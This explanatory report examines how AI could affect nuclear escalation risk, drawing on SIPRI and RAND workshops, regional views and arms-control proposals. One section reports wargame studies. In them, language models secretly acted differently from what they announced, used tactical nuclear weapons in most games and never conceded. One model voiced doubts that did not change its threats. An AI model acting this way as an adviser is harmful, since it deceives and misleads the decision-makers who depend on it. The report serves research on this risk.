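In SIPRI's first scenario of deliberate escalation, a state launches a preventive nuclear strike because its AI has found signs that an enemy is preparing to attack. Participants found many flaws in this scenario. A Russian expert doubted that anyone could build such a system, since its only training examples would come from wargames. Its designers would have to decide how much weight to give each sign, and might build their own country's assumptions about the enemy into the program.

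Participants also found it hard to believe that leaders would start a nuclear war because of an algorithm's prediction alone. They expected leaders to seek confirmation from other sources, including human spies, and possibly to wait until sensors detected a missile launch. This is reassuring if a government has time to wait, but a preventive strike is meant to hit the enemy before it launches, so a leader who took the prediction seriously would be under pressure not to wait. The program might also influence which other reports the leader found convincing.

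Several participants thought it more credible that a state would use nuclear weapons to make up for weakness in conventional war. The stronger side might become so superior, partly through AI, that its enemy had almost no other way to do it significant harm. North Korea was again the example of an insecure state that might rely on a growing nuclear arsenal. According to Boulanin and colleagues, AI would be only one technological cause of the imbalance. Politics would matter more, and the scenario would require a deep crisis or an actual war.

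Fear of a rival's AI might also lead a state to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness, which would give leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Some participants doubted that AI alone would cause this either.

| Scenario | Contribution of AI | Would it be enough alone? |
|---|---|---|
| A state misreads an unmanned vehicle as armed or nuclear | Makes the vehicle's purpose harder to judge | No, at least in the near term; more credible between Russia and the United States |
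| A third party forges video or audio | Makes a false provocation convincing | Unlikely, but it could raise tension quickly |
| A state strikes first because of a prediction | Reports signs of a coming attack | Unlikely, because leaders would want other evidence |
| A state uses nuclear weapons to offset conventional weakness | Adds to the enemy's superiority | No; it would take a deep crisis or a war |
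| A state raises its nuclear alert | Makes a rival's abilities harder to judge | Unlikely unless relations were already deteriorating badly |

### Would AI start a crisis or make one worse?

RAND's participants sounded more alarmed, since they agreed that AI could severely compromise strategic stability. But SIPRI applied a stricter test in these scenarios by asking whether AI alone would be enough to cause a nuclear war. Very few things would meet that test, and the false alarm of 1983 did not. AI could still make a crisis much more dangerous without starting it.

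AI could raise the risk of nuclear war without causing any crises, if it made each crisis more likely to escalate. As an invented example, suppose that two nuclear powers have a deep crisis once every 20 years, and that each crisis has a 1 per cent chance of ending in nuclear use. Nuclear weapons would then be used once in 2,000 years on average. If AI raised the chance to 3 per cent, the risk would triple, to once in about 670 years. Neither institute estimated how much AI would add to the risk.

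SIPRI's conclusion about causes is better supported, because its participants worked through specific chains of events and found where they would probably break down. RAND's concern about AI advisers is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because leaders would depend on an adviser most during a deep crisis, which SIPRI's participants thought necessary for the worst outcomes.

### Language models in simulated crises

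Neither institute foresaw that the leading candidate for an AI adviser would be a language model. Researchers began testing these models in simulated conflicts a few years after the workshops. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had them play invented countries, and most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises both experiments, among others.

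In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) went further by having three models lead rival nuclear superpowers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. On every turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match what it had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

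All three models used tactical nuclear weapons in most of their games.

| Share of each model's games in which it reached this level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The bottom row represents only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the accident rule escalated its less extreme choices, an expanded nuclear campaign in one case and a final nuclear warning in the other.

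No model chose any of the eight options involving a concession or surrender, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position. Nuclear threats also worked badly, as opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions.

Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its matches against other models. In games with one, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold every time and won six out of eight. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines might have thought it a cautious adviser. Payne concedes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the two effects.

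News reports differ on what the study's most quoted figure measures. Payne gives 95 per cent as the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which includes alerts and posturing, and King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* also describes it as a figure for threats. But Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* present it as the share with nuclear use. Payne's percentages for each model correspond to 32 cases in which a side reached tactical use or higher. Each game has two sides, so at least 16 of the 21 games, or about 76 per cent, must have included such use.

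Critics have questioned what the games measure. *Trigger-Happy AI?*, a post in a personal newsletter, attributes the results to the games' zero-sum rules, under which one side can gain only what the other loses, and notes that Payne used an older version of Claude. The argument about the rules is partly persuasive. Every game had a winner, and in one scenario Claude justified its boldness by citing an instruction to press its advantage because the opportunity might not return. But GPT-5.2 was restrained under the same basic rules when it had no deadline, so the rules cannot fully explain the results.

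Payne's tournament also had no human players, although Jack Clark, a co-founder of Claude's developer Anthropic, reported in *Import AI 446* (2026) that models used nuclear weapons more often and earlier than humans in the same scenario. Payne calls the rates high "by historical standards", but real leaders have known that real people would die, so history is not a fair comparison with a game. The study had not gone through peer review, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

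Jensen and colleagues tested models in a role closer to that of RAND's adviser. They asked eight models from American and Chinese developers to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and some of the wording to produce 9,514 questions, and asked each model every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

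Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, and Claude never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of the variation between countries may be reasonable, since their nuclear doctrines differ.

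The models were often inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked a second time might get very different advice. This is also a problem for sharing an adviser with the enemy, because even a perfect copy might answer differently from the original. But Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also recommended nuclear use most often.

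The difference between Payne's results and those of Jensen and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because a game lasts many turns and a model needs to use a nuclear weapon only once for it to count. A model with a 2 per cent chance of doing so on each turn would have about a 28 per cent chance over 16 turns, roughly the average length of Payne's games. That is still well below the 64 to 86 per cent he found. The rest of the gap probably reflects a hostile opponent, the pressure to win and the tendency of each escalation to prompt another.

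Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison either, so nobody can say whether 8 to 22 per cent is too high. Their format may also have encouraged escalation by offering four forceful options and only one peaceful one. For a small sample of the escalation questions, they let the models reject every option, and the models did so in 19 per cent of cases. All their questions were in English, and they cite work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese. The results are better evidence that advice from a language model is unreliable than that it is unusually warlike.

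### AI advice outside the nuclear forces

SIPRI's June 2025 paper *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, deals with AI used in conventional war. Some decision support systems only organise information, while others predict events or recommend actions. Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that even a system that makes no recommendations can influence a leader by how it presents the facts. They also think people may overestimate a system they can talk to in ordinary language. RAND expected victories in games to create unearned trust in AI, but fluent conversation could also create it.

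An AI system that advises conventional forces can cause nuclear escalation because conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. Suppose an AI system recommends a cyberattack on a satellite because the satellite helps the enemy's conventional forces. If the satellite also serves the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy may respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

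Chernavskikh and Palayer write that AI cannot yet exercise doubt as Petrov did. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation, but then threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. A leader may think an AI adviser is careful because it mentions doubts, even if those doubts don't affect its recommendations.

Official statements do not rule out such advisers. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying terms, to leave any decision on nuclear use to people. A government could keep that promise and still base its decision on an assessment written by a language model. As evidence that militaries are starting to use these models, Jensen and colleagues cite the American military's launch of its GenAI.mil platform in December 2025 and a *Washington Post* report of March 2026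 that Claude was central to the American campaign in Iran. Neither is evidence that a language model advises anyone on using nuclear weapons.

Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest requiring several people's approval at critical points before any nuclear use. In France, Russia and the United States, the leader alone can order a strike, while China may require a collective decision. More people would mean more chances for someone to object. But if they all relied on the same AI-generated assessment, they could easily all make the same mistake.

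## How did the answers differ between regions?

The contributors to SIPRI's three volumes mostly agreed that AI was dangerous because it might make a state lose confidence that it could retaliate, but they differed on which states this threatened. Euro-Atlantic contributors worried most that governments would rely on AI that did not work well enough, while Chinese contributors worried about effective American AI. India and Pakistan had so little military AI that the South Asian discussion was mainly about the future.

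Boulanin and colleagues later listed five ways an insecure nuclear-armed state might react to a rival's AI, which make it easier to compare the regions. The state might:

- compete in AI, perhaps fielding systems before they are reliable
- build or modernise nuclear weapons to offset an advantage it cannot match
- change its nuclear doctrine, for example by giving up a promise not to use nuclear weapons first
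- put its nuclear weapons on higher alert, so that it could launch them sooner
- automate the launch, so that retaliation would not depend on its leaders surviving.

### The Euro-Atlantic area and the ambiguity of Russia

Boulanin's summary of the essays from Stockholm described broad agreement that armed forces might underestimate or disregard the limits of AI. Some contributors feared that certain nuclear-armed states would be unable to resist adopting AI quickly and would lower their safety standards to stay ahead of competitors. A number of them also thought that AI worsened existing dangers rather than creating new ones.

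Euro-Atlantic experts seemed to agree that Western governments would not seriously consider putting nuclear weapons on fully autonomous aircraft or underwater vehicles. According to Boulanin and colleagues, American military leaders had repeatedly said they opposed the idea. This is easy to believe, because the United States, Britain and France already had crewed missile submarines that were very hard to find, and would gain little from a weapon that might escape their control. We can infer less about what they would do if they began to doubt that their submarines were safe.

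Experts found Russia's position harder to interpret because its leaders had said they valued human control over nuclear weapons, yet were developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Boulanin and colleagues, citing Horowitz, suggest that insecurity might be one reason for developing it. Russia was weaker than the United States in conventional weapons and missile defence, and a state that doubts its deterrent may accept a less controllable weapon.

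Vasily Kashin, a Russian contributor to Saalman's volume, says that Poseidon is meant to strengthen Russia's second-strike capability and that Russia saw underwater drones as a way to compensate for American superiority at sea. Russia's economy in 2018 was also less than a fifth the size of the American one, measured by purchasing power, so Russia had to concentrate on a few fields in which it hoped for a breakthrough, including AI.

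Poseidon may be compatible with the promise of human control, since a Russian leader could order the launch and leave the vehicle to guide itself to the target, much as a ballistic missile does. But a missile arrives within about half an hour, while Poseidon might take days to cross an ocean, and leaders might be unable to recall it if the crisis ended in the meantime. Hwang Il-Soon and Kim Ji-Sun, two South Korean contributors, point out that the explosion would also destroy the vehicle's reactor, making the contamination worse and longer-lasting. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had tested Poseidon under nuclear power.

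Perimetr, the Soviet semi-automatic retaliation system, is the main precedent for automating a launch. Putin suggested in October 2018 that it might be active again, though Boulanin and colleagues call his statements unsubstantiated. SIPRI's contributors disagreed about how Perimetr worked. Borrie writes that duty officers in a bunker made the final decision, while Li Xiang, a Chinese contributor, writes that the system would have launched automatically once its sensors detected a nuclear attack. If specialists disagree about a system from the 1980s, a government could easily misjudge how far a rival has automated its forces today.

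Russia was also the clearest example of a state that might respond to AI with more nuclear weapons. In 2014 the United States announced its Third Offset Strategy, an effort to keep its military lead through technologies such as AI and robotics. Boulanin and colleagues cite a report by Kashin and Michael Raska that Russia planned to borrow an American idea from the 1950s, when the United States relied on tactical nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces. Russia would now rely on nuclear weapons to offset American conventional superiority.

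They also thought Russia was likely to adopt a more offensive doctrine. Russia revised its doctrine in November 2024, though the war in Ukraine is a more obvious reason for this than AI. The new text treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack. It also allows Russia to consider nuclear use if it has reliable information that a massive attack by aircraft, missiles or drones has crossed its border. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) describes a wider trend, with nuclear-armed states beginning to mention advanced conventional weapons and non-nuclear states as threats in their doctrines.

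### East Asia and the fear of a "third strike"

China had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and relied on mobile missiles so that an attacker could not be sure of destroying them all, a condition Li calls "first-strike uncertainty". He feared that AI would remove this uncertainty by revealing how China deployed its launchers, which routes they took and where they would fire from. China would then have to put its weapons on higher alert, both countries would be more inclined to strike first, and the risk of nuclear war would rise.

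As evidence of American progress, Li cites a 2017 study by researchers at the University of Missouri, who trained a deep-learning program on 2,200 satellite images of surface-to-air missile sites. The program took 42 minutes to find such sites in China, with about 90 per cent accuracy, whereas a person would have needed nearly 60 hours. But an air-defence site is easier to find than a moving launcher, and Li acknowledges that the program had trouble with camouflage. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that AI could find China's whole mobile force, though it is good evidence that AI can speed up image analysis.

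Saalman reviewed 904 articles, papers and books in Chinese. American analysts often worry about false alarms, but she found that Chinese analysts worried much more about false negatives, in which China would fail to detect a fast, stealthy attack in time. She accepts that better reconnaissance could be stabilising if it made China less afraid of a surprise attack. But a system that misses fewer attacks usually raises more false alarms. Saalman also found little or no discussion in the Chinese technical writing of keeping a human in the loop.

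One Chinese expert at the Beijing workshop feared that American AI could turn China's second strike into a "third strike", meaning that China would suffer successive attacks before it could respond and might have nothing left to retaliate with. The expert said that China had not changed its official policy of no first use, a promise to use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack, but would have to take countermeasures in advance.

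Chinese experts worried about conventional attacks as well as nuclear ones. They were concerned about Conventional Prompt Global Strike, an American programme to develop fast, long-range conventional weapons, and about American missile defences. If China kept its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, it could not use its nuclear missiles to stop or answer an American conventional attack on them. This gives China a reason to qualify the promise even if it does not want to start a nuclear war.

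China could not rely on its submarines to solve the problem. According to Saalman, Chinese experts said that the submarines were already easier to find because the South China Sea is shallow and their engines are noisy, and that underwater drones would make them even easier to find. Li saw one benefit in better detection, since a navy hunting ordinary submarines would be less likely to sink a nuclear-armed one by mistake.

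China has since reaffirmed its declared policy of no first use, in its November 2025 white paper on arms control. But when SIPRI published its 2024 yearbook, it reported that China was believed to have some warheads on high operational alert for the first time. Li had predicted a higher alert level, but this does not show that AI was the cause, because China was also worried about American missile defence and conventional weapons, which would have been reason enough.

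Some contributors thought the usual focus on nuclear-armed states was too narrow. Cai Cuihong, a Chinese scholar, wanted the definition of strategic stability to include conventional forces and the behaviour of states without nuclear weapons. Arie Koichi, a researcher at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, suggested that military AI could undermine the American promise to protect Japan and South Korea. Cai's definition would cover such effects on allies, but a definition that broad makes it hard to say what would count as a loss of stability.

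### How much did North Korea's AI matter?

North Korea probably had the strongest motive in the region to adopt AI. Saalman thought it worried more than any other state there about its strategic inferiority and about decapitation, an attack that kills the leadership before it can order retaliation. Contributors disagreed about how much North Korea could do with AI.

Hwang Ji-Hwan, a South Korean political scientist, thought North Korean machine learning was at an early stage because the country's published research imitated foreign work. But he expected military uses in the near future, given North Korea's rapid progress in cyber operations. Su Fei thought that technical limits and sanctions would keep North Korea from delivering nuclear weapons by drone any time soon, and that Korean military AI still had limited implications for nuclear risk.

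Su was more concerned about cyberattacks. AI could help North Korea find unknown flaws in South Korean and American computer systems, possibly including those that control American nuclear weapons. That would weaken the protection the United States offers South Korea. North Korea would not need to build advanced drones for this, and it already had experienced hackers. But Su does not explain how the hackers would get from finding a flaw to disabling a nuclear command system, which is much harder.

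South Korea's AI might affect the risk of nuclear war more than North Korea's. The South Korean army was creating a drone unit whose main job was to watch North Korean nuclear and missile sites, and which could also attack in swarms during a war. Su thought the unit might undermine North Korea's deterrent. If so, South Korea could give North Korea a reason to launch early, even though South Korea has no nuclear weapons itself.

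According to Boulanin and colleagues, experts seemed to agree that North Korea's capabilities did not change nuclear deterrence relations, but feared that its systems would be prone to faults, hacking or deception. These views are consistent because primitive AI might give North Korea no useful military advantage and still cause an accident, especially if the government deployed it in a hurry.

### South Asia and the pressure on no first use

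India raised the subject ten years before it declared itself a nuclear power. In 1988 K. N. Singh, an Indian minister, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that nuclear command systems were "in danger of becoming increasingly automated". India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

By 2020 India and Pakistan were trying to catch up in military AI. Topychkanov's volume describes India's progress as modest compared with that of the United States, China and Russia, and Pakistan's as even less visible, partly because both countries' defence research and state industries were short of money and inefficient. The contributors did not think AI could cause a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, or between India and China, in the foreseeable future, but most thought adding it to Indian and Pakistani nuclear forces could affect stability. It might improve early warning and protect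 weapons, but it might also make each country doubt that its own weapons would survive an attack.

Topychkanov questions how well Cold War ideas of stability fit the region. He thinks the narrow idea, that neither side has reason to strike first or expects the other to, may still apply. He considers broader ideas developed since the Cold War less useful there. The relationship between India and Pakistan is also lopsided, because India has to deter China as well.

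Insecurity could influence which weapons India and Pakistan choose. Boulanin and colleagues argue that an insecure state may decide that autonomous nuclear weapons are worth the risk, citing Horowitz, Saalman and Saima Aman Sial, who wrote about Pakistan for Topychkanov's volume. By that reasoning, Pakistan should be more tempted than India because it is the weaker of the two. But in 2020 Pakistan also had less AI to use in such weapons.

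India and Pakistan reportedly had no early-warning systems, so neither could launch on warning. If a state in that position fears for its weapons, it has to hide them better, build more, put some at sea or allow commanders to fire them without orders from the capital. Topychkanov noted that both countries were already enlarging their arsenals and developing missile submarines and cruise missiles.

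India, like China, had promised not to use nuclear weapons first, but this policy was already under pressure for reasons unrelated to AI. In August 2019 Rajnath Singh, the defence minister, said that its future would depend on circumstances. Participants at SIPRI's workshops on both East and South Asia openly discussed whether China or India might abandon the promise. According to Boulanin and colleagues, several blamed that possibility on the American pursuit of "absolute security" in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, together with more accurate weapons and better missile defences. That argument applies more directly to China, since American forces do not target India in the same way. The pressure would reach India mainly through China's response.

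Giving up its promise not to use nuclear weapons first might make India feel safer from China but alarm Pakistan. Pakistan has long doubted that India would keep the promise, so losing it might matter less than any sign that India could find Pakistani launchers. If India dropped the promise and acquired good tracking systems at the same time, Pakistan would have strong reasons to keep its weapons ready to fire.

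Later writers describe AI as a more immediate concern in South Asia. Sethi (2026), writing for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), argues that military AI has stirred fears of a "splendid first strike", one that leaves the victim unable to retaliate. APLN's *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* focuses more on conventional forces. AI does not run nuclear launch systems in India or Pakistan, but according to the paper, its rapid spread through their other forces is already changing how a conflict might escalate. It could speed up weapons, leave leaders less time to decide and make it easier to deny responsibility for an attack. These effects are plausible, but SIPRI still describes Indian and Pakistani progress in AI as "underexplored", so it is hard to know how large the effects are.

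### Which reactions did the experts find plausible?

The table combines the judgments of individual contributors with those of Boulanin and colleagues, who do not always say which workshop an opinion came from.

| Reaction | Euro-Atlantic area and Russia | East Asia | South Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete in AI | Plausible; some feared that governments would lower safety standards | Plausible; weaker states did not want to fall behind | Both countries were interested but had made little progress |
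| Build or modernise nuclear weapons | Russia had openly discussed it | North Korea might be tempted | India and Pakistan might be tempted |
| Change nuclear doctrine | Likely for Russia | Participants discussed whether China would drop no first use | Participants discussed whether India would drop it |
| Raise alert levels | Russia and the United States could already launch within minutes | Li expected it if the United States could find China's launchers | Possible as India and Pakistan developed forces at sea |
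| Automate the launch | Unlikely for the major powers, despite Putin's remarks about Perimetr | Conceivable for North Korea | Boulanin and colleagues give no example |

Evidence was strongest for competition in AI. By 2020, China, France, India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had all published policy documents that presented AI as important to national power. According to Boulanin and colleagues, none of them clearly linked AI to nuclear deterrence. A government could therefore compete in AI for economic or conventional military reasons and still worry a nuclear rival.

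Experts were most sceptical about automation. SIPRI's participants noted that nuclear-armed states generally agreed it would be morally wrong to give up human control over a launch. But no formal agreement forbade it, and Boulanin and colleagues thought that an authoritarian state such as North Korea might use the threat of automatic retaliation to deter a decapitating strike. One Chinese expert in Beijing called the automation of nuclear response "a fact, rather than a guess". The expert seems to have been referring to the spread of launch on warning, in which people can still make the decision, so the remark may not conflict with the other experts' scepticism.

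It is reasonable to doubt that AI alone would make a country raise its alert level without a dramatic worsening of relations, because a government that trusts its neighbours has little reason to prepare for a disarming strike. But Li was describing a crisis between two countries that already distrusted each other, so this doubt does not refute Li's argument.

Alert levels can also rise for reasons that have little to do with fear of AI. China, India and Pakistan traditionally stored warheads separately from missiles, but Boulanin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that all three were reportedly moving away from this as they developed nuclear forces at sea. A submarine on patrol has to carry its warheads because it cannot return to port to collect them. A state that sends missiles to sea to protect them from attack might therefore also make them quicker to launch.

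### Is AI safer in the hands of the weaker side?

Boulanin and colleagues argue that the effect of AI depends partly on who has it. A dominant power that uses AI to improve its nuclear forces may undermine a weaker rival's deterrent and make the relationship less stable, but if the weaker power improves its forces this way, it may restore mutual vulnerability.

An invented example shows why the same improvement can have different effects. Suppose the stronger state has 1,000 missiles and the weaker has 100, and the weaker state believes it needs at least 20 survivors to deter an attack. If a first strike would destroy 60 per cent of its missiles, it would keep 40 and feel safe. If AI raised that figure to 90 per cent, it would keep only ten. But if the weaker state gained the same ability to destroy 90 per cent of the other's missiles, and had enough weapons to do it, the stronger state would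 still have 100 left. The weaker state could also use AI to hide its missiles, and if that cut its losses from 60 to 40 per cent, it would keep 60 without threatening anyone else's.

The United States and China are a good test of the argument. Li's account of American AI finding Chinese launchers fits it well, since the weaker side raises its alert out of fear of the stronger side's gain. He also recommends that the weaker side use AI to plan missile routes around satellite passes, improve camouflage and make its submarines quieter. The stabilising half of the argument holds too, because these measures, if they worked, would let China keep its missiles on lower alert and would do little to threaten American nuclear forces.

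But it does not hold for everything China might do with AI. If China used AI to launch on warning, it would be more exposed to false alarms. Saalman also thought that China might use swarms of drones to track and confront American ships or submarines that could be carrying low-yield nuclear weapons. The swarms might reduce China's disadvantage but make collisions and misunderstandings more likely.

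The argument also holds only if the stronger side accepts being vulnerable. Li wanted the United States and China to recognise their mutual vulnerability, which implies that at least one of them had not. An American government that did not accept it might respond to better-hidden Chinese missiles by improving its own tracking and missile defences. China would then have to improve its concealment again, and a measure that seemed stabilising would have become part of an arms race. Such a race is less dangerous than a disarming strike, but it does not meet SIPRI's definition of stability.

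By 2025 SIPRI was also warning that AI in non-nuclear weapons could give technologically limited states, including those without nuclear weapons, new ways to disrupt a stronger adversary's forces. The targets could include its nuclear command systems. A weak state that can disable a stronger one's communications narrows the gap between them, but also gives the stronger state reason to fear for its deterrent.

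With three countries, there may be no single weaker side. India is weaker than China but stronger than Pakistan. If India used AI to find mobile missiles, it might feel more secure against China, but Pakistan would have to worry that India could find Pakistani missiles too. Pakistan would have to plan for that even if Indian officials sincerely described the system as a response to China.

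## Which limits did the experts think possible, and what have states agreed?

RAND's participants doubted that governments could control military AI with treaties like those for nuclear weapons, and SIPRI's participants thought it was too early for a new treaty. They saw more promise in restricting sensors and bases, or in banning fully automated nuclear launch. Several nuclear-armed states have since pledged to keep people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but these pledges are not legally binding.

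### Why a nuclear-style treaty would not fit

According to Geist and Lohn, participants in San Francisco seemed to agree that governments could not copy the laws and norms that have held back the spread of nuclear weapons, because AI is too different from nuclear technology. Some differences are obvious, though Geist and Lohn do not list them. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which states make in specialised plants that inspectors can visit. Anyone with a copy of a program can make another in seconds, and software that recognises trucks in satellite pictures may help both a road planner and a missile crew.

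The policy specialists in Arlington were just as doubtful. Most thought arms control for AI was neither feasible nor desirable. Many called it practically impossible, or thought it would take extreme measures such as interning AI researchers. That is a good argument against trying to stop the spread of AI in general, but a weak one against banning a particular use, such as automatic launch, because such a ban would not require suppressing knowledge.

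### Controlling sensors and bases

A system for tracking missiles needs satellites or drones as well as software, and the San Francisco participants suggested that states could monitor and control the satellites and drones rather than the software. In SIPRI's final report, Boulanin and colleagues mention a similar idea, that states could keep autonomous reconnaissance vehicles out of certain areas or limit how long they operate. Such limits would be easier to apply to drones near a border than to satellites, which states also need for early warning and checking treaties.

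Geist and Lohn suggested verifiable agreements to keep weapons suited to a disarming strike a certain distance from mobile launchers, because in their model an attacker would need to station forces close to the launchers.

Suppose, as an invented example, that two rivals agree to keep these weapons at least 500 kilometres from the areas where launchers patrol. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour would take about 33 minutes to arrive. By then, a launcher moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 870 square kilometres. But a hypersonic missile flying at 6,000 kilometres an hour would arrive in five minutes, when the launcher could be anywhere within only about 20 square kilometres. The agreed distance would therefore have to depend on the speed of the weapons.

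This proposal is attractive mainly because a satellite can photograph an air base or a missile battery, but not what a program does. States could draw the line around a whole patrol region, so the owner would not have to reveal where its launchers were. The rule would work less well for submarines, which can approach unseen. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan could hardly keep their weapons 500 kilometres from each other's launchers.

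### Would hardware be the bottleneck?

The San Francisco participants also discussed controlling AI through data, skilled people or computing hardware. Several AI researchers argued that hardware might become the limiting factor, because the shortage of skilled people was temporary and training data would matter less as simulations improved. Few factories made components such as graphics processing units, the chips that do much of the computing for neural networks, so they thought governments might be able to build a control regime around them. Many other participants were sceptical.

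In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It could attempt this because so few companies supply them, as the researchers had pointed out. But the restrictions have not stopped China from competing. After a summit between the two countries in September 2026, Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said that the United States still had an advantage in AI but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to the American broadcaster VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

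Export restrictions are also a poor substitute for arms control, because one country imposes them on another to stay ahead, rather than both accepting limits. Boulanin and colleagues expected AI to be most destabilising where it widened the gap between rivals, so restrictions that keep one side ahead could add to the danger.

A shortage of the best chips would not necessarily prevent the uses of AI that worried the workshop participants, either. The University of Missouri program that found Chinese air-defence sites was trained on only 2,200 satellite pictures. Such a program needs far less computing power than a large language model, so chip controls are more likely to slow the development of advanced AI advisers than of software for finding missile launchers.

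### Could AI check a treaty?

RAND's Arlington group thought AI might help verify arms control treaties and so increase trust. For example, a program could check satellite pictures against the number of launchers a state had declared. One subgroup went further and suggested that a future AI system could essentially be the arms control regime, monitoring compliance and ruling on violations without human input. Geist and Lohn call the suggestion provocative.

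An AI system that judged whether states were complying with a treaty would apply the same rules to all of them, but rivals would first have to agree on who would train it and which data to use. A state could also fool the system with decoys, as it might an enemy's tracking system. If the system found a violation, governments would still have to decide what to do, which is often the hardest part of enforcing a treaty.

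A program that only counts weapons is more realistic, but software that can count mobile launchers for a treaty could also help an attacker find them. Rivals could avoid revealing targets to each other by giving a shared program only old photographs. An inspector can count launchers in photographs a week old, but an attacker needs to know where each launcher was a few minutes ago.

### SIPRI's four measures

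Boulanin and colleagues recommended a step-by-step approach, with four kinds of measure that states could take in sequence or at the same time:

- raising awareness, so that officials, scientists and companies in different countries share a vocabulary and a realistic idea of the danger
- increasing transparency, for example by publishing military AI doctrines, naming a contact for military AI in each government, and explaining how people will control AI in nuclear forces
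- working together on shared problems, such as how to test machine learning, keep AI away from terrorists and verify arms control treaties
- agreeing on concrete limits to AI in the nuclear sphere.

Feasibility was one of the main criteria Boulanin and colleagues used. A state acting alone can adopt a measure quickly but can also easily reverse it. International law has the most authority, but negotiations may take decades and produce only what every state can accept. Boulanin and colleagues therefore saw confidence-building measures as a useful compromise, because states could agree on them more easily than on a treaty and the measures might still include verification.

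They suggested starting with discussions among academics, which do not threaten national secrets. SIPRI's own workshops were discussions of this kind. Officials could then join to turn the ideas into policy, and governments could negotiate last. Joint research on testing also seemed promising, because every state has an interest in knowing that its systems are safe. Cooperation between armed forces would be more vulnerable to political quarrels.

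A state can disclose information about its military AI without anyone's permission, but rivals cannot easily check whether the disclosure is true because software is hard to assess from outside. Some disclosures could also cause alarm. If the United States published details of research on finding moving vehicles, for example, China would have more reason for its fears. Publishing rules on testing and human control would be less likely to cause alarm.

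Boulanin and colleagues thought that a universal policy of no first use would be one of the most effective ways to prevent escalation, though some workshop participants, notably Russians and Americans, disagreed. Boulanin and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that Russia, the United States, France or the United Kingdom would seriously consider such a policy. They also wanted Russia and the United States to take their missiles off high alert, which would give leaders more time to assess a warning, but called this unrealistic under the conditions of 2020.

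The most promising legal limit was a ban on fully automated nuclear command and control. Such automation seemed to make all SIPRI's participants uncomfortable. They had moral objections, and they thought it would greatly increase the risk of accidental or inadvertent escalation. Boulanin and colleagues could imagine states agreeing to a ban because it would leave them free to use AI elsewhere in their forces. States could also frame the rule as a duty to keep meaningful human control over any launch.

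A ban would be hard to verify, because inspectors would have to read the code of a nuclear command system, and no nuclear-armed state is likely to let them. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that a ban might have to do without verification, like the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. That precedent is discouraging, since the Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme. States may have less reason to cheat on automatic launch, because a secret system cannot deter anyone, but a government might still want one to reassure itself that it could retaliate.

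Boulanin and colleagues also considered where states could discuss such measures. They thought the reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, already covered too many issues and relied on diplomats who might lack technical knowledge. Among United Nations forums, only the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and can set up groups of experts, seemed suitable to them.

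### National promises of human control

The US promise in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" was a statement of national policy, and France and the United Kingdom have made a similar one. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the French and British policy of keeping human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". A later government in any of the three countries could change its policy without breaking a treaty.

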